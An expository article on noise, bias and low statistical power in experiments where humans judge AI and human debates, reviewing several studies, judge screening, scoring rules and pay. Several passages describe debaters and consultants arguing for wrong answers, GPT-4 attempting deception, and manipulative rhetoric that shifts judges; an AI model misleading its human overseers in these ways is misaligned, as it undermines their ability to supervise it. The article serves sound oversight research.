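# Noise and low statistical power in human judgments of AI debates

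## What human-judge debate experiments measure

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two debaters, usually two copies of one AI model, defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is correct. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that a model rewarded for winning debates would learn to tell the truth, because a lie should be easier to expose than to defend when the debaters are equally skilled.

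That hope depends on the judge. If people tend to pick the answer that sounds better, training will reward models for sounding better. Since 2022, several research groups have therefore asked people to judge debates on questions with known answers and counted how often the verdict was right. The results range from about 50% to 88%, but they don't all measure the same thing, and some are based on fewer than 100 judgments, where a judgment is one judge's verdict on one question.

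### One question, argued both ways

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) includes a complete example. It comes from a science-fiction story in which a machine runs an alien ship with a man named Kane and other humans aboard. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with the bounty hunters pursuing the passengers.

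The writer defending the correct answer quotes the machine begging Kane not to hurt himself, since its masters "will be displeased" by damaged passengers, and points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer quotes the same line but argues that the masters are bounty hunters, because there are several of them and bounty hunters typically want captives in good condition. In the counter-arguments, the opposing writer calls the correct argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and quotes a line about rabbits in a snare. The writer defending the correct answer replies with the machine's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

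That last quotation nearly settles the question, but a judge who has not read the story cannot find it and has to rely on a debater to quote it.

The question comes from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts that most human debate studies have used. Its stories are fiction, so a judge is unlikely to know the answer beforehand. Its hard questions are those that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the text, but that readers with unlimited time got right. The gap between hurried and careful readers stands in for the gap between a person and a more capable AI.

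### Debate and consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) developed a protocol that several later experiments built on. The judge reads a question about a story and two possible answers, but never sees the story itself, and begins by stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters, who have the story, then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that the judge may comment or ask questions, and the debaters reply in turn, using at most 750 characters each, of which up to 250 may be quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations, so a debater can misread the story but cannot pass off an invented passage as real. At each turn the judge revises the probabilities and either stops or takes a small points penalty for another round. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story.

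In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed the length of debates at three rounds and 900 words. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript.

A debate result means little without a baseline, and the usual one is consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers. That answer is assigned at random, so the consultant argues for the correct one half the time. The judge, who does not know whether the consultant's answer is correct, can ask questions before choosing between the same two answers. Consultants get twice the space of a single debater so that each round contains as much argument as a round of debate.

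Suppose the consultant in the alien-ship case was assigned to argue for the bounty hunters. Then nobody in the conversation has a reason to quote the line about questioning and examining. The judge would have to think to ask what the masters want, and then notice if the reply is evasive. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

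Consultancy imitates a bad case of the usual way of training AI on human feedback, in which a person rates a model's answer and may be unable to tell a true answer from a plausible one. The imitation is deliberately harsh, since the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time and a real assistant may well be right more often. This even split makes the comparison with debate fair by giving both protocols the same starting point, but a win over consultancy does not show that debate is better than the help people normally get from an AI system.

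### Why accuracy is the usual outcome

Judge accuracy is the share of judgments that match the known correct answer. Researchers favour it because, if training rewards whichever debater wins, it is the share of rewards that go to the right side. They can also measure it without rating the quality of the arguments.

For consultancy the figure is an average of two rates, which Khan and colleagues write out as

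accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy with a correct consultant + accuracy with an incorrect one).

Judges' accuracy can depend heavily on whether the consultant argues for the right answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 74% of all sessions with human consultants, but in only 60% of those where the consultant was dishonest. The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because it was bad at deceiving them.

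Accuracy is easier to interpret alongside the lowest and highest scores we could expect. Guessing between two answers gives 50%. Khan and colleagues showed some judges only the question and the two answers, and they scored 60%, so wording or common sense helped a little. People who can read the whole story reach about 89% on the hard questions. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable score on their own, more strictly filtered set at roughly 92.5%, since some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. A score of 84% is therefore only about 8.5 points below that maximum.

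Judges' measured accuracy can depend on how abstentions are counted. In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges who read arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% and abstained 7.1%. Judges without the arguments were right 74.8% of the time. With abstentions excluded, accuracy was 78% with the arguments and 81% without them. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, accuracy excluding abstentions was 83% in both conditions.

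When judges may already have an opinion, researchers ask for it both before and after the session. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did this with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used statements about science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted an existing supersonic airline market in the 1970s. Their judges began at 41.3% accuracy, below chance, largely because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half the judges held a false general belief (for example, that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft) and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. Of the debate judges who started with such a belief, 20% chose the true statement beforehand, compared with 62% of the others. The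 result of a study like this is the change in judges' answers, so the final accuracy means little without the starting accuracy.

### Noise and bias

Measured accuracy can differ from the value a researcher wants to estimate because of noise or bias. Noise is variation in verdicts that would average out with enough judges and questions. For example, one judge might skim the transcript, and another might happen to be assigned several difficult stories. Bias is a systematic shift that more data of the same kind would not remove.

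Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried to bias human judges. They had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, they then had one side's arguments rewritten with a manipulative technique: anchoring the judge on an early point, padding the case, using needless jargon or committing a logical fallacy. They did this equally often for the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

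Judges picked the first-speaking side 66.9% of the time when that side used the technique and 49.7% when its opponent did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the shift towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Having ten times as many judges read the same debates would make the estimate more precise but would not eliminate the shift. Overall accuracy would barely change, because the manipulation helped the right side about as often as the wrong one and its effects mostly cancel. A study that reported only accuracy could therefore have missed the problem.

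In the same experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a first-speaker advantage. They may be right, but the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier. Separating these explanations would require more stories, not just more judges on the same four, because differences in difficulty would then start to average out while a real first-speaker advantage would remain. Differences in difficulty therefore count as bias if the experiment is repeated with new judges on the same stories, but as noise if it is repeated with new stories.

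### The standard error of a percentage

Noise, unlike bias, has a predictable size. Score each judgment 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If judges are right with probability *p*, a single judgment has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent judgments has that variance divided by *n*. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured percentage and the true one:

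standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If judges are right 80% of the time, the standard error of their measured accuracy is 5.7 percentage points with 50 judgments, 4 points with 100, and 2 points with 400. Quadrupling the number of judgments halves the error. In about 95% of experiments, the measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a result of 80% from 50 judgments is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 91%. With 400 judgments, the range narrows to 76% to 84%. The standard errors are slightly larger when accuracy is close to chance, reaching 7.1, 5 and 2.5 points at 50% accuracy.

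Most of the interesting claims are about the difference between two protocols, and an estimate of that difference includes the noise in both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. In the main comparison by Michael and colleagues, judges were correct in 84% of 154 judgments of human debates and 74% of 96 judgments of human consultancies. The standard errors are 3.0 and 4.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points. The 95% interval for debate's ten-point advantage therefore runs from about zero to about 20 points. The reported p-value of 0.04 is consistent with this interval. Debate probably helped, but the improvement could be trivial or very large.

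When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in the same experiment, judge accuracy was 78% for debate (87 judgments) and 80% for consultancy (76 judgments). Michael and colleagues report no significant difference, but these data don't show that the two methods are equally accurate. The confidence interval for debate's two-point deficit runs from roughly −15 to +10 points, so it only just includes an advantage as large as the one they found with human debaters.

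The formula assumes independent judgments, an assumption few of these studies meet. When one person judges thirty debates, or ten people judge debates about one story, the verdicts are correlated and the formula usually understates the uncertainty. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests and add robustness checks. The standard error also doesn't account for bias. If the honest side always spoke first, an accuracy estimate from four thousand judgments would have a standard error below one point but could still be off by ten points.

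### The main human studies

The earliest experiment in this group comes from *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges had 90 seconds with a story. Some saw only the text, others also saw quotations that a writer had picked for each answer, and a third group saw the quotations and a written argument for each side. The quotations raised accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't raise it further. Because the two sides had written independently, without answering each other, the researchers suggested that a real exchange might do better, and the two-turn experiment followed.

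In the table below, "v" separates debate from consultancy unless the entry gives another comparison.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Task | Judgments | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowdworkers | Human writers | Stories, 90 seconds' access | 3 per question in each condition | No gain from arguments over quotations alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 screened freelancers | Human writers | Stories, up to 5 minutes' access | 2 per judge and question | 72.2% with arguments v 74.8% without |
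| Michael and colleagues | 19 trained participants | Humans; separately, GPT-4 | Stories the judge cannot read | Humans: 154 and 96; GPT-4: 87 and 76 | Humans: 84% v 74%; GPT-4: 78% v 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Stories the judge cannot read | 953 over all conditions | 88% v 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 screened crowdworkers | GPT-4o | COVID-19 claims | 448 and 448 | 70.1% v 60.0% |
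| Carro and colleagues | 507 crowdworkers in five conditions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Science and technology claims | 92 and 80 in the conditions shown | Debate: 41.3% before, 57.6% after; consultancy: 51.3% before, 48.8% after |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 crowdworkers | AI models, some using manipulative rhetoric | Detective stories | 369 | 8.6-point shift towards the manipulative side |

The judges in four of the seven studies were crowdworkers, people who take on short paid tasks through an online platform, usually with little training. Rahman and colleagues selected theirs from 650 candidates, aiming for equal numbers with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19, and each judged several claims. In the two 2026 experiments, each participant judged only one debate or consultancy.

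Other experiments used trained judges. Michael and colleagues used 12 members of New York University's debate team, six members of their own research team and a master's student, and all 19 both debated and judged. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them and kept 21. Those judges made 6,476 judgments during the project, but the published comparison uses only the 953 from the final test phase. The freelancers in the two-turn experiment were more like these trained judges than like the crowdworkers, since they had all completed a pilot and the researchers kept only the better half of 32.

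Carro and colleagues call the field's results mixed, which matches the table. Both experiments with human-written arguments and limited access to the story found no benefit. Debates between humans over a hidden story did show a benefit, though with the wide interval calculated above. The evidence from Khan and colleagues is stronger for judges who read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) than for those who took part in the exchange (p = 0.048). The ten-point advantage that Rahman and colleagues report came mostly from judges with mainstream views, for whom it was 15.2 points. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

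The rise in accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured depends on a small number of people. Of 92 judges, 19 moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 moved the other way. That imbalance is hard to attribute to chance, even after the researchers corrected for running many tests (p = 0.028). The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Judges were nine points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the standard error of that difference is 7.6 points.

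Liu and colleagues measured how far judges were pulled towards one side, whether or not that side was right, so their result does not belong on the same scale. Their judges were right about 52% of the time overall, and about 51% of the time in debates without any manipulation, which is close to guessing. But because every participant read a debate, there was no comparison group that judged the mysteries another way, and the experiment cannot show whether debate helped judges, hurt them or made no difference.

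## Recruiting judges who differ in skill

The two best judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them. Each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, while overall accuracy was 84%. A research group can change its result by recruiting different people if gaps like these reflect ability, but picking judges by their scores will achieve little if the gaps are mostly luck.

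### Skill and luck in one judge's score

The standard-error formula also applies to a single judge. In the final test by Khan and colleagues, 21 judges made 953 judgments, or about 45 each, of which roughly 22 were of debates. For a judge whose true accuracy is 88%, the average for debates in that test, the standard error over 22 debates is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 22), or about 7 percentage points.

Suppose all 21 judges were equally skilled. Each would have a 6% chance of getting all 22 debates right, so we should expect about one perfect score. We should also expect two judges to score 77% or less. Someone reading the scores could easily mistake these chance differences for differences in skill.

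Some of this luck comes from what each judge was given to read. Khan and colleagues varied which questions each judge saw as debates and which as consultancies, and they generated a new transcript every time. Two judges who saw the same question as a debate therefore read different arguments, and perhaps only one saw the decisive quotation.

To estimate how much judges really differ, we can subtract the variance that chance would produce from the variance of their scores:

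variance of true accuracy ≈ variance of judges' scores − *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

For example, if the judges' debate scores had a standard deviation of 9 points, their variance would be 81. Chance would account for 48 of that, and the remaining 33 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 points in true accuracy. With only 21 judges, this estimate is uncertain, because equally skilled judges could easily produce a standard deviation anywhere from 5 to 9 points.

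The same numbers give a more sensible estimate of an individual judge's accuracy. Since 33 is about 40% of 81, we should expect a judge to keep about 40% of any lead over the average when judging a new set of debates. A judge with a perfect score is 12 points above the average, so the best estimate of that judge's true accuracy is about 93%.

Michael and colleagues report that two judges together got 36 out of 36 right, but the researchers picked this pair afterwards as the best of up to 19 judges. Two judges with an accuracy of 84% would get a perfect record only about once in 500 attempts, which would be impressive if someone had named the pair beforehand. Even a pair named in advance could have a true accuracy of about 90% and still get all 36 right.

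Half of the judges reached 90% accuracy. With 154 debates among 19 judges, each judged about eight on average, and a judge with eight debates has to get all of them right to reach 90%. If every judge were 84% accurate, about a quarter would do that by luck, so the higher share hints at real differences in skill. But some participants worked much faster than others, so some may have judged only three or four debates, and a perfect score on so few can easily be luck.

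When each person gives only one judgment, as in the experiments by Carro et al. and Liu et al., researchers cannot separate ability from luck. A group in which everyone has a 60% chance of being right produces the same data as a group in which 60% of people are always right and the rest are always wrong.

### A mixed-effects model of judges

Michael and colleagues had particular reason to worry about differences between judges. They collected data from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and their pool of participants changed during that time. If the better judges did more of the human debates, debate would look better than it is.

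To check this, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each protocol while allowing judges to differ at random. It gives the probability that judge *j* is right in setting *s* (human debate, for example) as

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β*ₛ* + *uⱼ* + *uₛⱼ*)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The number inside the brackets is the log-odds of a correct verdict. β₀ is the log-odds for a typical judge in a human debate, and β*ₛ* is the change when the setting is *s* instead. The term *uⱼ* is the judge's general skill compared with the average, and *uₛⱼ* is the judge's extra strength or weakness in that setting. The researchers report the variance of each *u* rather than a value for every judge.

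The estimated β₀ is 1.8, so a judge of average skill is right σ(1.8) = 86% of the time. General skill has a variance of 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. A judge one standard deviation below the mean (log-odds 1.35) is right 79% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above it (log-odds 2.25) is right 90% of the time.

For the other settings, the same calculation adds the extra variance to the 0.2 that all settings share. The percentages in this table follow from the published estimates.

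| Setting | Change in log-odds | Extra variance | One SD below the mean | Typical judge | One SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | 0 | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | −0.5 | 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 0.0 | 2.8 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

Human debate still beats human consultancy after this adjustment, though the difference is barely significant (p = 0.0487). Changes in the pool of judges therefore don't seem to explain the ten-point advantage.

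In the last row, a typical judge does as well with a GPT-4 consultant as with two human debaters, yet overall accuracy was only 80% because the weaker judges pull the average down. A judge one standard deviation below the mean does barely better than chance. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie or get it to make a good case for the other answer. Perhaps only some judges discovered these tricks.

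I would not put much weight on the exact size of that variance, however.

The estimate comes from 76 sessions, about four per judge if all 19 took part, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. The model also fixes the extra variance for human debate at zero. Because a variance can't be negative, no other setting could have come out as less variable than human debate.

Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with different judges. Their judges' scores varied less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because scores varied widely when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Chance explains some of this difference, since it alone spreads scores by up to 9 points at the 78% accuracy seen in consultancy, compared with 7 points at the 88% seen in debate. Each judge also saw only about 11 consultants arguing for the wrong answer. If judges are right 70% of the time in such sessions,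 the standard error of one judge's score is 14 points. A real difference is still plausible, because consultancy relies on the judge to ask for missing evidence and some people are better at asking.

Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream and sceptical views to assess COVID-19 claims. After debate, mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time and sceptics 69.0%. After consultancy, the figures were 55.9% and 64.3%. They conclude that debate evens out performance across belief groups, but the 8.4-point gap in consultancy has a standard error of about 4.6 points even if every judgment is independent. The evidence that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics is also weak, because the two groups' gains over consultancy differ by 10.5 points, with a standard error of about 6.3.

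### Screening recruits

Khan and colleagues began with 30 people from Pareto, a platform that finds workers through referrals. Pareto had vetted them for fluent English and general reasoning. After a week of training, each recruit answered 24 hard questions, split equally among the protocols, without learning the correct answers. The researchers then cut the group to 21 by removing everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality.

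Recruits were deliberately not selected on accuracy, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, and a selection method that needs the answers would be of little use there. In a later check, ranking the recruits by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

Selecting judges who agree with each other automatically raises agreement, so high agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that the task is clear or the judges are reliable. This selection also works only when the majority is usually right. In one of the detective stories used by Liu and colleagues, about a missing briefcase, 29% of judges identified the culprit. Screening for agreement on such cases would keep the judges who believed the wrong argument and dismiss those who rejected it.

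A test of 24 questions is also imprecise. At 85% accuracy, the standard error of one recruit's score is about 7 points, so many of the people removed for low scores would have scored low by chance. If true accuracy among recruits has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, roughly the spread in human debates in the table above, then removing the lowest-scoring quarter raises the average accuracy of those who remain by only about 1.4 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain is about 3 points.

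Screening helps even less when a study compares protocols and every judge sees both, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, because differences in general skill largely cancel out. Its main benefit is removing people who guess. If a quarter of judges guessed under both protocols, a true ten-point advantage for debate would shrink to 7.5 points, and a study would need nearly 80% more judgments to detect it.

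A study that keeps only strong judges describes an unusual group of people, and this selection may also change the size of the effect. In the model fitted by Michael and colleagues, a judge whose general skill is one standard deviation below average is about 14 points more accurate in human debate than in human consultancy. For a judge one standard deviation above average, the advantage is 8 points. The difference is partly due to the shape of the model, which gives strong judges less room to improve, but real judges near the maximum score would also have less room. The study could therefore underestimate how much debate helps everyone else.

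Researchers could reduce this problem by letting the rejected recruits judge some of the test questions too, and publishing results with and without them. Using a selected group is reasonable in a study of whether debate can work at all, but not in a study of how it would work with ordinary raters.

### Crowdworkers and trained judges

Trained judges were right in well over 80% of debates about hidden stories, while crowdworkers in the three more recent experiments were right in about 52% to 70%. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks, the debaters and the judges' prior beliefs also differed.

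Comparing studies that used the same collection of stories doesn't solve the problem. Michael and colleagues list several reasons why they found a benefit when the earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues did not. Their debates could always go another round, so a debater had to expect a reply to any lie. Their judges could ask questions and could not skim the story. Michael and colleagues also chose the questions for debate differently, and they warn against comparing the absolute scores. Khan and colleagues later found that asking questions made no difference to accuracy, which weakens one of these explanations but not the others.

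The judges were different too. The university debaters recruited by Michael and colleagues all had at least a year of competitive experience, as did three of the six researchers, and the master's student had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The judges had also debated in the experiment, so they knew from practice how to build a dishonest case. The six researchers were co-authors of the paper and knew what the experiment was meant to test.

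The distinction between crowdworkers and trained judges is also blurry. Khan and colleagues call their recruits crowdworkers, but those people became trained judges by spending weeks on the task. Selection, instruction and practice all separate them from the participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, who spent about 15 minutes on it.

None of these experiments randomly assigned judges to be trained or untrained, so none isolates the effect of training. In the closest comparison, Khan and colleagues kept the task and pool of judges the same over several rounds of testing while changing the prompts, word limits and ways of optimising GPT-4 debaters. Accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92%. This suggests that such details matter less than the task or the judges, but it doesn't show which of those two matters more.

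Researchers could test the effect of training directly by recruiting all judges from one pool, training a random half, and giving both halves the same transcripts. The transcripts would need to include consultancies as well as debates, since training might raise accuracy in both formats and leave the difference between them unchanged.

### Experience as a guide to skill

Liu and colleagues asked their participants how much experience they had judging debates and taking part in them, and how familiar they were with detective stories and puzzles and with the manipulative technique in the debate they had read. None of the four measures predicted better accuracy, so this questionnaire would not have helped to identify good judges.

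People who knew detective stories well were correct 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least (p = 0.048). This is probably weak evidence of a real difference, because with four independent measures and no real effects, there is a 19% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05.

There was also no clear sign that familiarity with the manipulative technique helped people resist it. The estimated odds of siding with the manipulative debater did not change with familiarity, which was rated on a seven-point scale. The 95% interval for each extra point runs from a 13% decrease to a 14% increase, so over the whole scale the odds could fall by more than half or double.

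The experiment was poorly suited to detecting expertise because judges' overall accuracy was close to chance and varied from 29% to 72% depending on the story they received. Experience may matter more when debates contain enough evidence for a skilled reader to use. For now, there is no good reason to select judges by self-reported experience.

The kind of evidence judges relied on may be more informative. Judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. However, most of the judges who relied on physical evidence had read one of the two easier stories. In the story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on it were right, against 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, 63% of those who relied on it were right, against 76% of the rest. Relying on physical evidence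 seems to help when the crucial clue is physical.

### Judges who already know the answer

A high score can also come from knowledge rather than skill at weighing arguments. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in an experiment that Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2022. People in that experiment answered difficult questions while chatting with a language model, with no debate involved, and did better than either the model or people alone.

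On exam-style factual questions, Recchia and colleagues found that people whose final answer was right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. People who sent no messages were the most accurate. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, but not for questions about long stories that people had no time to finish.

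They suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of questions, both overall and among those the person doesn't know. The pair then scores 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%, which is better than the model alone, even though nobody has evaluated an argument. The person catches the model's mistakes only on questions they could already answer. As models are used for questions that nobody can answer unaided, people following this strategy will defer to the model every time.

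The message counts don't prove that people behaved this way, because harder questions would lead even a careful judge to ask more and still be wrong more often. But if people did behave this way, a judge who looks skilled on factual questions may just be well informed, which matters for recruitment.

Hiding the story from judges largely keeps prior knowledge from affecting their scores. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's opening probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%, so prior knowledge can't explain much of the difference between judges' scores. In consultancy, judges also can't score well by always deferring to the consultant, who is right only half the time, because that would give them 50% accuracy.

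In the consultancies that Rahman and colleagues ran on real-world claims, judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 75% of the sessions where the consultant argued for it. Judges who started out right gave up their answer in 51% of the sessions where the consultant argued against it. Both figures would have been 100% if the judges had deferred blindly, so they could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. Sceptics were harder to mislead, giving up a correct answer in 39% of such sessions compared with 60% for mainstream judges.

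People who don't defer to an AI model may do worse than if they had. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 crowdworkers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with GPT-3.5 available to consult. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a one-turn debate between the two answers were right 73% of the time. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

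## Paying judges and keeping their attention

Even a skilled judge can skim a transcript and pick an answer at random. Suppose a fraction *e* of judges do this under both protocols, and the rest are right with probability *p*. Guessers are right half the time, so measured accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*/2

When we subtract one protocol's accuracy from the other's, the *e*/2 cancels and a true difference *d* shrinks to (1 − *e*)*d*. The number of judgments a study needs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so guessing multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − *e*)². If a fifth of judges guess, the study needs about 56% more judgments.

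The required increase in judgments is larger than this, because guessing also pulls accuracy towards 50%, where the standard error is larger. If attentive judges would score 84% and 74%, the study needs about 86% more judgments. The same arithmetic applies to judges who always side with the first speaker or always believe the consultant, if that makes them right half the time.

Unequal effort biases the comparison between protocols as well as diluting it. Suppose attentive judges would be right 80% of the time under both protocols, but 10% of judges guess in debates and 20% guess in consultancies. Judges would then be right 77% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, and collecting more data would not remove the gap. This is a realistic worry because consultancies seem to be more tiring. The human debates run by Michael and colleagues were only 68% as long as their consultancies,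 and when Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 12 of the 16 who replied found debates easier to judge. Whether such a gap is an error depends on the research question. If people would also lose patience with a real AI consultant, their lower effort is one of consultancy's flaws.

### Inattention in the wrong verdicts

Both research groups labelled the causes of their judges' wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues concluded that the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts in human debates. Khan and colleagues found that their judges had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of wrong verdicts. In another 4%, the judge's written explanation supported one answer but the judge had clicked on the other.

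These percentages represent only about 9 of 24 wrong debate verdicts in the earlier experiment and 14 of 57 in the later one, plus two misclicks. Judges made a mistake involving inattention in about 6% of all debates in the earlier experiment and 3% in the later one.

Inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 5% and 2% of all consultancies in the two experiments, close to the rates for debate. It was a factor in a smaller share of wrong verdicts in consultancy (20% and 11%) than in debate, but only because consultancy produced more errors of other kinds. Neither experiment suggests that judges paid much less attention under one protocol than the other.

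Better attention might not have corrected all these verdicts. A wrong verdict could receive several labels, and mistakes in the earlier experiment's human debates received an average of 2.42. The most common label, applied to 46% of these mistakes, was that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and even an attentive judge could not have known that evidence.

The researchers also assigned the labels themselves and knew the correct answers, so an overlooked argument may have looked clearer to them than it did to the judge. The four members of Michael's team who did the error analysis had also debated and judged in the experiment, so they may have labelled some of their own mistakes.

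Neither group labelled the correct verdicts, so we don't know how often inattentive judges were right. If they were guessing, about half their verdicts would have been correct, and the true rates of inattention would be about 12% and 6% of debates. If inattention were equally common in consultancy, it would shrink a ten-point advantage for debate to about nine points.

### A score that charges for extra rounds

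Michael and colleagues gave judges a score intended to make them think carefully without prolonging the debate:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

The best possible score is zero. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge scores −0.15 for assigning 90% probability to the correct answer, −1 for assigning 50%, and −3.3 for assigning 10%, so a confident mistake lowers the score much more than an unsure answer does.

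The rule rewards judges for stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a judge thinks answer A is 80% likely to be correct but reports a probability *r*. The expected score, before the penalty, is

0.8 log₂ *r* + 0.2 log₂(1 − *r*)

Reporting 80% gives an expected score of −0.72. Reporting 99% lowers it to −1.34, because the score is so low in the one case in five where A is wrong, and reporting 60% gives −0.85. For any belief *q* and report *r*, the slope of the expected score is proportional to *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* = *q*. The round penalty is the same whatever the judge reports, so it doesn't change which report gives the best expected score.

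The penalty affects only the decision to continue. A judge who is 90% sure has an expected score of −0.469 before the penalty, and one who is 92% sure has an expected score of −0.402. The gain of 0.067 exceeds the penalty of 0.05, so the judge should continue for another round if it is likely to raise confidence to 92%. The break-even point is about 91.5%.

A judge at 90% who was certain to end up at 92% for the same answer should already be at 92%, so a judge at 90% must see some chance of moving the other way. The calculation is exact if the judge expects to finish 92% confident in one answer or the other, which would mean switching answers about 2% of the time. More often, a new round might strengthen or weaken the case. If the judge expects to move up to 95% two-thirds of the time and down to 80% otherwise, the expected gain is only 0.037, and stopping is the better choice.

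### Why judges stopped early

An on-screen bar graph showed judges the score the rule would give them if either answer proved correct. The researchers ranked judges on a leaderboard by average score. Even so, in 25% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and stopped at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

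Michael and colleagues suggest that they had not accounted for the time and effort of judging another round. Judges had to wait for both debaters to write and then read up to 1,500 more characters. If this deterred judges as much as the official penalty did, the total penalty would in effect be 0.10, and a judge at 90% confidence would continue only if they expected to reach about 93%.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that stopping early caused the mistakes is incomplete because the researchers do not say how many correct verdicts also came after one round. Judges may stop early when a case looks easy and usually be right. There were also only about six mistakes after one round.

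Judges also sometimes stayed longer than was good for their score. A judge who entered 50% and left immediately would have scored −1, while the average was −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies. Only human debates did better, at −0.89. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall, since four of them lower the score by 0.2. Judges could not have known in advance that the extra rounds would help so little, but they evidently didn't learn from the leaderboard to leave unproductive sessions.

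The remedies Michael's team proposes include requiring another round after the opening statements and after any change of side, and rewarding correct verdicts more generously. Khan and colleagues instead fixed every session at three rounds, partly to prevent early stopping. This ensures that the arguments appear on the judge's screen, but the judge can still skim them.

### Wages and bonuses

Khan and colleagues paid the judges who competed on the leaderboard a flat $35 an hour for training, testing and the experiments, and describe no bonus for accuracy. Hourly pay gives judges no reason to rush, since they earn more per verdict by taking more time, but it also gives them no financial reason to concentrate.

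A fixed fee rewards speed. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session they expected to last 15 minutes, so a participant who finished in ten minutes earned $27 an hour instead of $18. To encourage accuracy, they paid a $0.50 bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

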